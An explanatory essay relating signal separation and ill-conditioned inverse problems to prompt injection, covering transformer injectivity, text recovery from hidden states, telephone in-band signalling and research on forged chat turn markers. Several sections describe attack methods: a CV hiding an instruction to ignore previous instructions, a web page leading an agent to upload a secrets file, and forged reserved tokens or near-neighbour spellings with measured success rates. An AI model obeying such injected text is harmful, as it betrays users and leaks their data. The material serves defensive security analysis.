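# Why signals that can be recovered in principle may not be separable under attack

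## What it means to separate signals, and what an attacker changes

Signal separation is the task of recovering individual signals from observations that mix them. The textbook case is a room with two people talking and two microphones. Each microphone picks up both voices, in proportions that depend on where it stands. Leaving out delays and echoes, the two recordings are

m₁ = a·s₁ + b·s₂
m₂ = c·s₁ + d·s₂

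where s₁ and s₂ are the voices and the numbers a, b, c and d describe how loudly each voice reaches each microphone. Mathematicians use the term forward map for the process that turns the underlying signals into what someone observes. In this room the forward map is just the table of four numbers, the mixing matrix. Working back from the recordings to the voices is the inverse problem, and for anyone who knows the four numbers, school algebra solves it: s₁ = (d·m₁ − b·m₂) / (ad − bc), with a similar formula for s₂.

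The voices can be recovered in principle only if the denominator, ad − bc, is not zero. If it is zero, both microphones record the same mixture at different volumes, and infinitely many pairs of voices fit the recordings. Otherwise, different voices always give different recordings, so exact recordings would identify the voices. The map from voices to recordings is then called injective. But if the denominator is tiny compared with a, b, c and d, dividing by it magnifies any errors in the recordings. Such a problem is ill-conditioned, and the condition number measures how bad the magnification can get.

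### One stream of text, several authors

A related problem arises when an AI assistant reads a web page for its user. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are chunks about the length of a short word or part of a longer one, and it receives the user's request and the web page as one sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how this sequence also includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning. The surrounding software wraps each passage in role tags, which show whether the text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. System instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat tool output, which includes web pages, as information rather than as instructions.

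The model therefore needs to identify provenance, the true source of a piece of text, whatever its wording suggests. The comparison with the microphones is inexact because microphones add voices together, whereas the token stream places passages end to end. The passages mix only later, as successive layers of the network combine each token with those before it. Each layer represents a piece of text as a vector of numbers, called its hidden state, which may or may not preserve provenance in a usable form.

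Researchers can use a linear probe to check whether a hidden state contains a signal. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as "user" or "tool", from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

A common measure of such a classifier is AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC can be misleading when there is an attacker. With 1,000 user passages and 1,000 tool passages, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.999 still misranks 1,000 of the million possible pairs, and an attacker only has to find passages like the ones in those pairs.

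The attack is prompt injection, in which a language model obeys text from an untrusted source as if it were an authorised instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. This is an indirect injection, because the candidate only writes text that the recruiter's system will later read.

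Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal. In one test by Ye and colleagues, an agent (a model that can take actions, here by running commands) was asked to summarise a web page with a hidden instruction to send away a file of secrets. An attempt counted as a success when the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. This rate measures only the attacks researchers tried, and a cleverer attack may succeed more often.

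An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. The familiar case is a photograph that an image classifier mislabels because of pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a broader definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, including a prompt injection. They focus on security, where attackers often don't need to keep a change small. The narrower definition suits inverse problems better, because the usual concern there is how a small change in the observation affects the answer.

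### Control tones on the voice line

The telephone network had a version of this problem decades ago. Bell's long-distance exchanges controlled their lines with tones that travelled on the same path as the callers' voices, which engineers call in-band signalling. *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling* (Weaver and Newell, 1954) describes the scheme, in which a steady tone, at 2,600 cycles per second in the newer equipment, meant that a line was idle and no tone meant that it was in use.

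Speech also contains some energy at 2,600 cycles, so a voice could imitate the signal by accident. The main protection was "guard action", in which the receiver compared the energy at the signalling frequency with the energy in the rest of the voice band and responded only when the tone stood out for long enough. Weaver and Newell compared receivers tuned to several frequencies, most of them over about 20,000 calls, and found that false signals became much rarer as the frequency rose. In one series of observations at 2,600 cycles, they tried to trace the cause of each of 69 false signals. They attributed 48 to speech, and the long "e" in "feet" was the usual cause at that frequency. They attributed another 10 to electrical disturbances in the circuit and 2 to an adult whistling.

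This worked well as a defence against accidents, though not perfectly. Leonard's 1967 patent, *Elimination of talk-off in in-band signaling systems*, mentions subscribers' complaints that birds, bells and chimes had cut off their calls.

Callers could also produce the tone deliberately. Bell's technical articles of 1954 and 1960 had published the frequencies, and according to the Computer History Museum, in *Telephone "Blue Box"*, building devices to generate them became mainstream after *Esquire* magazine cited those articles in 1971. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that a plastic whistle from a cereal box also made the right sound. Callers usually dialed a free number and played 2,600 cycles, so that the far exchange treated the line as idle. They then stopped the tone and sent the tones for the number they wanted, while the billing equipment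 went on recording a free call. Guard action did not prevent this, because a pure tone has no energy elsewhere in the band and so passes the receiver's comparison more easily than any vowel. The 1954 figures, in which whistling was a curiosity, did not indicate this risk.

Leonard's remedy was a filter that weakened any 2,600-cycle sound from the caller by about ten decibels before the exchange added its own tone. This is a sensible place for a filter because the wiring still keeps the caller's sound separate from the exchange's. But ten decibels is only a factor of ten in power, which is enough for chimes but which a determined caller can overcome by turning up the volume.

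The lasting fix was to move signalling off the voice line. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (1978), a Bell Labs article, describes a signalling channel completely independent of the one the customer uses. The reasons it gives are speed and capacity, not fraud prevention. Once an exchange worked this way, whistling had no effect at any pitch, because the sound had no path to the control equipment. The great advantage of this physical separation is that no receiver has to distinguish commands from other sounds by the sound alone.

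Databases can separate data from commands in a comparable way. An SQL injection attack smuggles commands into a field meant for data, and parameterised queries stop it by passing the user's input in a form that the database engine cannot run as an instruction. Language models have no such separation inside the prompt. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, traces many of the security weaknesses in applications built on these models to data and instructions arriving in the same channel. Schneier on Security adds that people want a model's behaviour to change in response to what it reads, which makes the telephone fix hard to copy.

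### Exact observation and the worst input

A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) remarked that role tags look like in-band signalling and asked whether engineers had not already learned to avoid it. The comparison is half right, because role tags do travel in the same stream as the text they mark. But in the telephone network, a caller could produce the genuine control tone, and the far exchange received the same sound whoever had made it. No improvement to the receiver alone could have recovered the tone's origin, even in principle.

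An attacker who writes a malicious web page is in a weaker position. As Ye and colleagues put it, the provider controls the tags and the attacker controls the style. As long as the software prevents outsiders from inserting real tags, the stream still marks the true source of every passage. Missing information therefore can't explain the injections that still succeed, at least not at the point where the text enters the model.

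Signals are recoverable in principle if different signals always give different observations. If F is the forward map, this means that F(x) ≠ F(x′) whenever x ≠ x′. The condition concerns exact observations and sets no minimum size for the difference, so two observations that differ by one part in a billion satisfy it as well as two that have nothing in common.

A system is robustly separable if no change within the attacker's power makes it assign a signal to the wrong channel. This concerns the worst input an attacker can supply, and it depends on the forward map, the method that works back from the observation, and what the attacker can do. For example, the same telephone receiver was very reliable when the only sounds that might confuse it were vowels and canary song, which nobody had chosen to fool it.

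Robust separation requires some recoverability. If two situations call for different answers but produce identical observations, any method will get one of them wrong. Only the fact that determines the answer has to be recoverable, though. Knowing that a hidden state came from a web page does not require reconstructing the whole page. But recoverability does not guarantee robust separation, and attacks on an otherwise accurate system exploit signals that are recoverable but not robustly separated.

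### Noise, small perturbations and free choice

How wide that gap looks depends on the kind of disturbance. Suppose a method for reconstructing million-pixel images greatly magnifies errors in a single direction, meaning one particular pattern of brighter and darker pixels. Random noise that spreads evenly over all directions puts only about 1/√1,000,000, or a thousandth, of its size into that pattern. An attacker who knows the pattern can put the whole disturbance there, so a disturbance of the same size causes an error roughly a thousand times larger along that direction. Tests that use only random noise may therefore miss the weakness.

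That targeted disturbance is a small worst-case perturbation. The attacker starts from a given input and looks for the most harmful change of size at most δ. This search is easiest in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the system completely. NIST concedes that this is a very strong assumption but defends it as a way of testing against worst-case adversaries. The size limit lets the defender bound the damage. If a method magnifies errors by at most a factor K, then no perturbation of size δ can move the answer by more than K·δ.

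Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of attackers who differ in how freely they can choose the input. The most restricted attacker is given an input and can make only changes that no person could detect, while the least restricted can submit any input. Between them are attackers who can write whatever they like as long as it looks genuine or keeps some necessary content. Most prompt injection is closer to the unrestricted end. In the threat model of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the adversary controls or influences web pages, documents, code repositories or tool outputs, and needs no access to the model's internals.

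In such a case, there is no original web page from which to measure δ, because the attacker writes the passage from scratch. Like the telephone caller, the attacker supplies one of the signals instead of disturbing an observation of signals that others supplied. The bound K·δ still holds, but it gives no useful guarantee when the attacker can make δ as large as they like. The attacker still cannot rewrite the user's request or the role tags, and may have to keep the page looking innocent to human visitors.

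### The hypothesis and the order of testing

One proposed explanation of these failures, from the theory of inverse problems, is that the separation is possible but ill-conditioned. Different sources leave different traces in what the system observes, but in some directions the traces differ so little that a small change in the input causes a large error in the answer.

A "small" change is easy to define for an image but not for a freely written passage, so testing the hypothesis on text first requires a measure of distance. The most likely measure is distance between hidden states, where two passages that share almost no words may still be close together. Ye and colleagues report that injected text does come to lie among text of the role it imitates. This is the kind of closeness the hypothesis requires, but it could have other causes. Training may never have taught the network to keep the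 roles apart, in which case the problem is what the network learned rather than how hard the roles are to separate. A model may also represent the source correctly and follow the instruction anyway. The same researchers point out that outputs alone can't show whether a model misidentified a role or ignored it.

Image reconstruction is the best place to begin, because engineers usually know the forward map there and can compute its properties directly. Image classifiers have no such convenient map, and language models add the attacker's free choice of text. In each setting, someone deciding whether to rely on a separation can work in the same order:

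1. Check that the signal is recoverable in principle from what the system observes.
2. Calculate how much errors can grow on the way back from observation to signal.
3. Attack the system with the worst inputs that a realistic adversary could supply.
4. Find the cause of any failure, and in particular whether it lies in the forward map, in the method of inversion or in what the system does with a correct answer.
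5. Strengthen the separation at that point.
6. Attack again, this time with attacks designed for the new defence.

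## Checking whether the signal can be recovered at all

In a language model, the signal to recover is the source of each passage. Two recent theorems appear to conflict on whether it can be recovered. The first implies that a model's hidden states almost always preserve everything in the prompt, including the role tags. Under the second, no defence inside the model can perfectly separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. The conflict arises from one assumption behind the second theorem. Neither theorem sets a minimum distance between the hidden states.

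### Why different prompts almost never collide

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) studies decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. The hidden state at each position in these networks depends only on the token there and the ones before it. The paper's forward map takes a prompt to the hidden state of its last token, which the model uses to predict the next token. A collision occurs when two different prompts give exactly the same state.

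Collisions are unlikely, even though several parts of a transformer lose information when taken alone. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales a vector to a standard size, so a vector and its double come out almost the same. But a network receives prompts built from a finite vocabulary, up to a maximum length, rather than arbitrary vectors, and finitely many points in a space of thousands of dimensions will rarely coincide.

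The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the network's parameters θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide exactly where h is zero. A standard transformer combines sums, products, exponentials, divisions by nonzero numbers and smooth activation functions. This makes h real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area.

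A single choice of parameters that gives s and s′ different last states rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off the rest of the network, so that the last state is that token's embedding (the vector that first represents it) plus a vector for its position. If the prompts differ only earlier, they set an attention head, a component that carries information between positions, to attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ.

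Training starts from random parameters, and a draw from a bell curve, or any other distribution with a density, has zero probability of landing in a set of measure zero. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero. The proof also shows that a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of parameters but can't squash a region with volume into a set without any. The probability of a collision therefore remains zero after any finite number of training steps.

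Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer but warns that the argument leaves out clipped gradients and low-precision updates, both common in practice. A more basic gap is that computers store parameters with a limited number of digits, so the settings a real machine can represent form a finite set, which has measure zero. "Probability zero" in the theorem therefore doesn't strictly rule out collisions on any actual computer, and the evidence for real models has to come from tests.

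### Collision tests and text recovery

Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code and compared the models' states for about five billion pairs of prompts. They counted two states as a collision if they were within one millionth of each other, and found none in any model they tested. The closest two states at the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart. The researchers then took the ten prompts with the closest states, extended each with every token in the vocabulary and compared the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B, and again they found no collisions. The closest pairs they inspected in two larger models were pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

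These results are strong for ordinary text. But the 100,000 prompts were a random sample, and the larger search extended only ten of them, by one token each. An attacker would search for near-collisions much more directly.

They also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers text from hidden states. It needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position, not just the last. Starting at the first position, it runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt takes at most 1.28 million trials, whereas checking every possible ten-token prompt would take about 10⁵¹. SIPIT also uses gradients to try likely candidates first. On GPT-2 Small, an early and fairly small language model, it recovered all 100 twenty-token prompts tested exactly, in an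 average of 28 seconds each.

The last state alone also identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery to future work. A signal can therefore be recoverable in principle even if nobody knows how to recover it in practice.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried another search on the same small model. Unlike SIPIT, which tests real tokens throughout its search, their method adjusts a free vector until it reproduces the observed state, and only then checks the real tokens nearest to that vector. It exactly recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts from web text when it checked up to 2,000 nearby tokens, and 97.5% when it checked up to 10,000. The wider search also used twice as many adjustment steps and a different number of prompts. Doubling the steps alone gave about 84% in a separate run, so the wider search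 probably accounts for about half of the improvement.

The errors were concentrated on some of the most common tokens in English, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their embeddings lie in a crowded region, where a slight error in the adjusted vector selects a neighbouring token instead. The embeddings of names and numbers have more space around them, and these tokens were easier to recover. The weakness was in the search method, not the forward map, though the errors resemble those caused by ill-conditioning. On the same 100 prompts, the more thorough version of this method recovered 96% and SIPIT recovered all of them.

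### Rounding and long prompts

SIPIT tolerates a limited amount of noise. If the two closest candidates at some position give states a distance Δ apart, an observed state off by less than Δ/2 is still nearest to the correct candidate's state. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this with 4-bit quantisation, which rounds each of a model's weights to one of about sixteen levels. On quantised versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT recovered 50 ten-token prompts without error.

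This is weaker evidence of noise tolerance than it seems, because rounding the weights creates a slightly different network, which may keep its own states well apart. Rounding the hidden states is a more direct test, which von Strauss ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the sample, no pairs of prompts collided at 8 bits, but 1,713 pairs did at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding used one scale for each layer, set by the layer's largest value, so a more careful scheme might cause fewer collisions.

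The same half-distance appears in a theorem von Strauss proves about disturbances in general. Let m be the smallest distance between any two states in a set of prompts. No two states can meet if each moves by less than m/2, but the closest pair can meet at the midpoint if they can move by m/2.

At any fixed precision, some collisions are certain once prompts are long enough. Each state in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits per number there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different states. Each token is one of about 128,000 (nearly 2¹⁷), so beyond about 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than states, and some prompts must share a last-token state. Most of these prompts are gibberish, and recovering provenance takes far less information than recovering the whole text, but the injectivity theorem no longer guarantees that the state preserves the information about provenance.

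A simpler example of near-collision appeared a year earlier. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that the two last-token states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, if positional information fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, when one string of ones was a single digit longer than another, the difference between their states was near the limit of machine precision at about 50 tokens. In a similar task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart.

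This doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem, which allows any distance above zero. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the collapse covers only the case of a repeated last token, and there is no obvious way to use it to hide a role tag. For more ordinary text, von Strauss found that the smallest distances, relative to the size of the states, stayed fairly steady as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, but the movement per changed token tended to shrink in the hardest cases.

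### The argument that separation is impossible

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They define a model as secure if its control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, use a tool or write to memory, depend on what untrusted text means and never on how it is encoded. They argue that nothing inside a standard transformer can guarantee this.

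Their argument begins with the problem of guessing a passage's source from a hidden state. Suppose that trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, and that their states follow the distributions P and Q. Any guessing rule labels some set A of states as trusted. It makes a mistake when a trusted state falls outside A or an untrusted one falls inside, so

error = ½(1 − P(A)) + ½Q(A) = ½(1 − [P(A) − Q(A)]).

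The best rule chooses A to make P(A) − Q(A) as large as possible. That largest value is the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions, and the lowest possible error is ½(1 − TV). This error is 50%, the same as a coin toss, when the distributions are identical (TV = 0), 5% when TV is 0.9, and zero when the distributions never overlap (TV = 1).

This formula is standard and correct, so the question is whether the distributions overlap. They clearly do for a single token's initial embedding, because "the" has the same embedding whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues found that between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages. But the states that matter for identifying a source come later, after the network has combined each token with its context. Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions of these later states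 overlap, but don't prove it.

Pant and colleagues support the assumption with measurements from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They averaged the hidden states within each of 300 texts from system prompts and 300 from users' messages, then compared the two groups using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. The discrepancy rose from 0.61 at layer 0 to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. They interpret this as substantial overlap.

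The statistic can't establish whether the signal can be recovered. It compares smoothed versions of the distributions, so two sets that share no points can still score close to zero if their points lie near each other. Averaging each text into one vector also discards detail that might reveal the source. And system prompts differ from users' messages in subject and style, so the comparison doesn't isolate differences due to source.

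### Testing the assumption of overlap

The injectivity theorem gives a direct way to test the assumption. Suppose arithmetic is exact and outsiders can't insert role tags. Every possible token sequence that ends inside a trusted passage goes in one group, and every one that ends inside an untrusted passage goes in another. The opening tag comes before the passage, so each sequence already contains the correct label and can't belong to both groups.

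If a state could come from both groups, two different sequences would produce the same state, which injectivity rules out. The two sets of states are therefore disjoint, so the total variation distance is 1 and the lowest possible error is zero. Under these conditions, the assumption of overlap is false with probability one at every layer where the state can depend on the tag.

If outsiders can insert genuine tags, Pant and colleagues are right that the source can't be recovered, just as the source of a control tone couldn't be recovered on the old telephone lines. They are also right that rounding hidden states can never increase total variation distance (TV), because it can merge states but not split them.

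The theorem does not apply to several architectures that enforce a separation. One design encodes trusted and untrusted text in separate networks that connect only through a restricted interface. Another blocks attention from untrusted text to the parts of the model that make control decisions. In a third, a program outside the model decides which actions are permitted. The theorem also does not cover provenance tags that outsiders can't write and that every layer preserves unchanged.

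An ordinary role tag that only the server can insert fits neither their account of forgeable markers nor this last exemption. Outsiders can't forge the tag, but the network can mix it with everything else. In exact arithmetic, this mixing almost never erases the tag.

Part of the argument holds even without any overlap. Attention allows untrusted text to influence control decisions, and training can cover only finitely many of the ways to encode a request. Correct behaviour on the training examples therefore doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest, but this doesn't prove that every such model fails.

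### Why total variation is not enough

A TV of 1 offers limited reassurance because TV doesn't measure how far apart the values are. Suppose every trusted passage gives the number 0 and every untrusted passage gives 0.01. Without noise, the two are perfectly separable and TV is 1, just as it would be if the numbers were 0 and 1,000.

If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best boundary is halfway between the two points, at 0.005, which is half a standard deviation from each. Noise carries a value across that boundary about 31% of the time, so TV falls from 1 to about 0.38, although the original numbers haven't changed. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the error rate would be about three in ten million. With 0.1, it would be 48%, hardly better than guessing.

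An attacker who can push the untrusted value down by slightly more than 0.005 defeats the halfway rule every time. Whether a real attacker can do this depends on how far a change in the text moves the hidden state and how large a difference the next stage needs. For a linear map, the singular values measure how much the map stretches each direction, but injectivity alone provides no such measure.

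### When the tokenizer erases the source

Injectivity also depends on where the forward map starts. The theorem starts with tokens, but a passage has a source before software converts it to tokens. If that software gives a forged tag and a genuine tag the same token, the source is lost before the model runs.

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that text in a malicious tool result can reach a model as a real turn marker. Chat models usually mark the start and end of each turn with reserved tokens, which have their own learned embeddings. If a tool result contains the characters of such a marker, the tokenizer, the program that converts text to tokens, may encode them as the reserved token or as several ordinary tokens. The paper confirms that the reserved token can be produced this way in vLLM, a common program for running models. Both versions look identical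 in a log, and the server's operator decides which one the model receives.

The experiment measures how much the encoding of forged turn markers affects whether an attack succeeds. Each test case placed a forged change of turn inside a tool result, and the attack counted as successful if the model's next output called a tool the attacker had named. In one condition, the forged markers kept their reserved tokens, while in another the tokenizer encoded the same characters as ordinary tokens.

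The second condition makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might affect the model by itself. Zhan and colleagues therefore added a control that kept the reserved tokens but broke up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the token counts matched. The attack success rate in this control stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original attack, so the extra tokens made little difference. Encoding the markers as ordinary text usually made a large one:

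| Model | Harmful action: reserved markers, matched length | Harmful action: ordinary tokens | Data theft: reserved markers, matched length | Data theft: ordinary tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 99.2% | 49.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 92.7% | 27.2% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% |

The attack success rate fell by 39 to 66 points in three of the four model families. Zhan and colleagues ran each test three to five times because identical runs sometimes gave different results. How the server groups requests changes the order of its arithmetic, and the resulting rounding differences flipped 0.8% to 23.7% of individual outcomes, depending on the setup.

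Qwen3-8B is the exception. Its rate fell by only 8 points for harmful actions, and the difference for data theft was too small to distinguish from chance. This model writes out its reasoning before it acts and can apparently infer a new turn from the marker's text. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, the gap for harmful actions widened to 50 points. The attack with reserved tokens became slightly more successful, while the success rate of the version with ordinary tokens fell to 35.8%.

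The usual protection is a setting in Hugging Face's widely used tokenizer library that encodes special tokens as ordinary text. It works only for tokens declared "special" in a model's configuration. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and found 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of them, covering 255 of the models, the setting misses some tokens that mark tool calls, tool output or the model's reasoning. On the four models they tested with such tokens, forged blocks made only from these tokens were 9 to 20 points more successful than the same text in ordinary tokens.

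A more reliable fix is to encode untrusted text separately, with reserved-marker recognition turned off. This changed no tokens in 545 harmless tool outputs from a standard set of agent tasks. These results apply to models that people run on their own servers. The study didn't cover hosted services that reject reserved markers in users' text.

Correct encoding restores the information about the source, but attacks can still succeed. For each model, Zhan and colleagues searched between 115 and 133 alternative spellings of the markers without reserved tokens. The best ones came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended attack. On three of the four models, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose embedding was near the reserved one.

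A related test on Llama-3.1-8B replaced only the reserved markers' embeddings with those of the nearest ordinary tokens, and the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time. Using the embedding of a different reserved token worked almost as well, at 96.1%. The first result would be expected if the model struggles to distinguish nearby vectors, but the second suggests that it may simply have learned to treat a broad range of vectors as the start of a new turn. The nearest ordinary token may also not be close to the marker. On Qwen3-8B, the ordinary token nearest to one reserved marker has a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

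## Calculating how much the inversion amplifies errors

When a forward map is linear and known, as with a mixing matrix and many scanners, an analyst can calculate in advance how much an error of a given size can change the answer.

### Hadamard's three conditions

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out what makes a problem well-posed:

1. A solution exists.
2. The solution is unique.
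3. The solution depends continuously on the data, so a small enough change in the data causes only a small change in the solution.

A problem that breaks any of these conditions is ill-posed. Measurement errors alone can make existence fail. If three microphones record two voices, recordings with small errors usually fit no pair of voices exactly, so engineers choose the pair that fits best. For exact observations, uniqueness is the same as recoverability in principle.

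Continuity doesn't limit how fast the answer can change as the data change. Every invertible matrix has a continuous inverse, even if that inverse magnifies errors a billion times. Among linear problems, continuity fails only in infinitely many dimensions, for example when mathematicians treat a blurred image as a continuous function rather than a grid of pixels. Deblurring on a computer is a finite version of such a problem, as Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2022) point out in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*. A finer grid allows finer detail, which blurring weakens most. The finite problem can therefore satisfy all of Hadamard's conditions and still become more ill-conditioned as the grid gets finer.

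### Dividing each error by its singular value

Suppose that Anna and Ben are the two people talking in the room with two microphones. The left microphone picks up both voices equally, and the right one picks up Ben 1% more loudly:

left = Anna + Ben
right = Anna + 1.01 × Ben

The mixing matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). Its determinant, ad − bc, is 0.01, which is not zero, so exact readings identify the voices. If Anna speaks alone at volume 1, the source is (1, 0) and the readings are (1, 1). If Ben speaks alone at volume 1, the source is (0, 1) and the readings are (1, 1.01). An error that raises the right-hand reading by 0.01 while Anna is speaking therefore makes the recovered source Ben. The calculation is still correct, because (0, 1) is the only source that fits the altered readings.

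The singular value decomposition shows where this sensitivity comes from. For any matrix, it gives perpendicular directions in the space of signals that the matrix sends to perpendicular directions in the space of observations, scaling each by a factor called its singular value. In this room, one direction is very nearly the sum of the two voices, with a singular value of about 2.005. The other is very nearly their difference, with a singular value of about 0.005, so the microphones record the difference much more faintly than the sum.

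To invert the matrix, we divide each component of the observation by its singular value, which also divides the error in that component. If the observation contains an error e, the error in the answer is

Σᵢ (uᵢ · e / σᵢ) vᵢ

where σᵢ is a singular value, vᵢ is its direction among the signals, uᵢ is the matching direction among the observations, and uᵢ · e is the part of the error that lies along uᵢ. Here, inversion halves an error in the sum of the voices and multiplies an error in their difference by about 200.

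Another error of the same size can move the answer further than the one that turned Anna into Ben, where size means length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the readings. The original error changed one reading by 0.01, which moved the answer by 1.41 because the change lay partly along the strong direction. Someone who could alter both readings would raise the left one by about 0.007 and lower the right one by the same amount. That error also has length 0.01, but it lies almost entirely along the weak direction and moves the answer by 2.

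The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, which is about 402 for this matrix. It limits how much inversion can magnify relative errors. An observation of length ‖y‖ must come from a signal of length at least ‖y‖/σ_max, and an error of length ‖e‖ can move the answer by at most ‖e‖/σ_min. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

relative error in the answer ≤ (σ_max / σ_min) × relative error in the observation.

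Switching the speaker from Anna to Ben changed the readings by 0.7% and the answer by 141%, so the inversion amplified the change by a factor of 200. Amplification reaches its maximum of 402 only when the error falls on the difference between the readings and both people speak about equally loudly, which makes the readings as large as possible.

For an attack, the absolute gain, 1/σ_min, is sometimes more useful than the condition number. If an engineer makes both microphones ten times as sensitive to the voices and the interference stays the same, the interference shifts the answer only a tenth as far, although the condition number is still 402. The change doesn't help if it amplifies the interference by the same factor.

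### Random errors and chosen errors

Now take an observation with 10,000 dimensions in which one singular value is 0.005 and all the others are 1. Inversion multiplies an error along the weak direction by 200 and leaves every other error as it was. A random error spreads evenly, so on average each direction receives one ten-thousandth of its squared length. The average squared gain is

(200² + 9,999 × 1²) / 10,000 ≈ 5,

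and its square root is about 2.2. Armentano (2008), in *Average-Case Perturbations and Smooth Condition Numbers*, proves the general formula. The root-mean-square gain is the square root of the sum of the squared gains, divided by the square root of the number of dimensions.

In random tests, this system would therefore seem to roughly double errors, but an attacker who knew the weak direction could multiply them by 200. Even in a million such tests, the largest gain would typically be only about 10.

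Random tests can still give an upper bound on the worst gain. The sum of the squared gains is at least the square of the largest gain, so by Armentano's formula the worst gain is at most √m times the root-mean-square gain, where m is the number of dimensions. *Stochastic Vs Worst-case Condition Numbers* (2008) gives a bound of the same order for computational problems in general. In the example, a thousand random trials would measure the root-mean-square gain to within a few per cent, and multiplying it by 100 gives a bound of about 224, not far above the true 200. For a million-pixel image, the bound is a thousand times the measured root-mean-square gain, which may be too high to be useful. If the map is not linear, the calculation holds only for changes small enough that the map is nearly linear over them.

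Numerical analysts have good reasons to care less about the worst case, since they usually deal with rounding errors. In *Wilkinson's bus*, Lotz and Noferini (2019) recall a remark attributed to James Wilkinson, a pioneer of the field, about the worst case of a standard method for solving equations: "Anyone that unlucky has already been run over by a bus." Their own example is an eigenvalue problem whose correct answer is 1. Its condition number is infinite, and arbitrarily small changes to the problem can put the eigenvalues anywhere. Standard software still returned the 1 correct to 16 digits, along with three meaningless values.

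Lotz and Noferini explain this by noting that the harmful changes are rare. They propose "weak" condition numbers, which leave out a small share of the possible directions of change and so predict the accuracy of such computations much better. Weak condition numbers are the wrong measure for assessing an attack, because an attacker looks for the directions they leave out.

### Giving up part of the signal

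Regularisation limits the growth of errors by giving up the parts of the signal that are hardest to recover. In Tikhonov's version, the analyst chooses the signal x that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + α‖x‖²

where A is the forward map, y is the observation and α is a positive number. The second term penalises large answers. Where plain inversion multiplies a component of the observation by 1/σ, Tikhonov's method multiplies it by σ/(σ² + α). This factor is never more than 1/(2√α), however small σ is.

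With α = 0.0001 in the room with two microphones, the gain on the difference between the voices falls from about 200 to 40. The method keeps σ²/(σ² + α) of the true signal, which is almost 100% for the sum of the voices but a fifth for their difference. Even when the readings are exact, it returns about (0.60, 0.40) instead of (1, 0) when Anna speaks alone, and about (0.40, 0.60) instead of (0, 1) when Ben does.

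With regularisation, the error of 0.01 moves the answer by 0.28 instead of 1.41, but it still changes which voice seems louder, because regularisation shrinks the difference between the voices fivefold along with the error in that difference. This helps someone who wants a recording without wild distortions, but not someone who only has to decide who is speaking, which is the decision that matters for robust separation.

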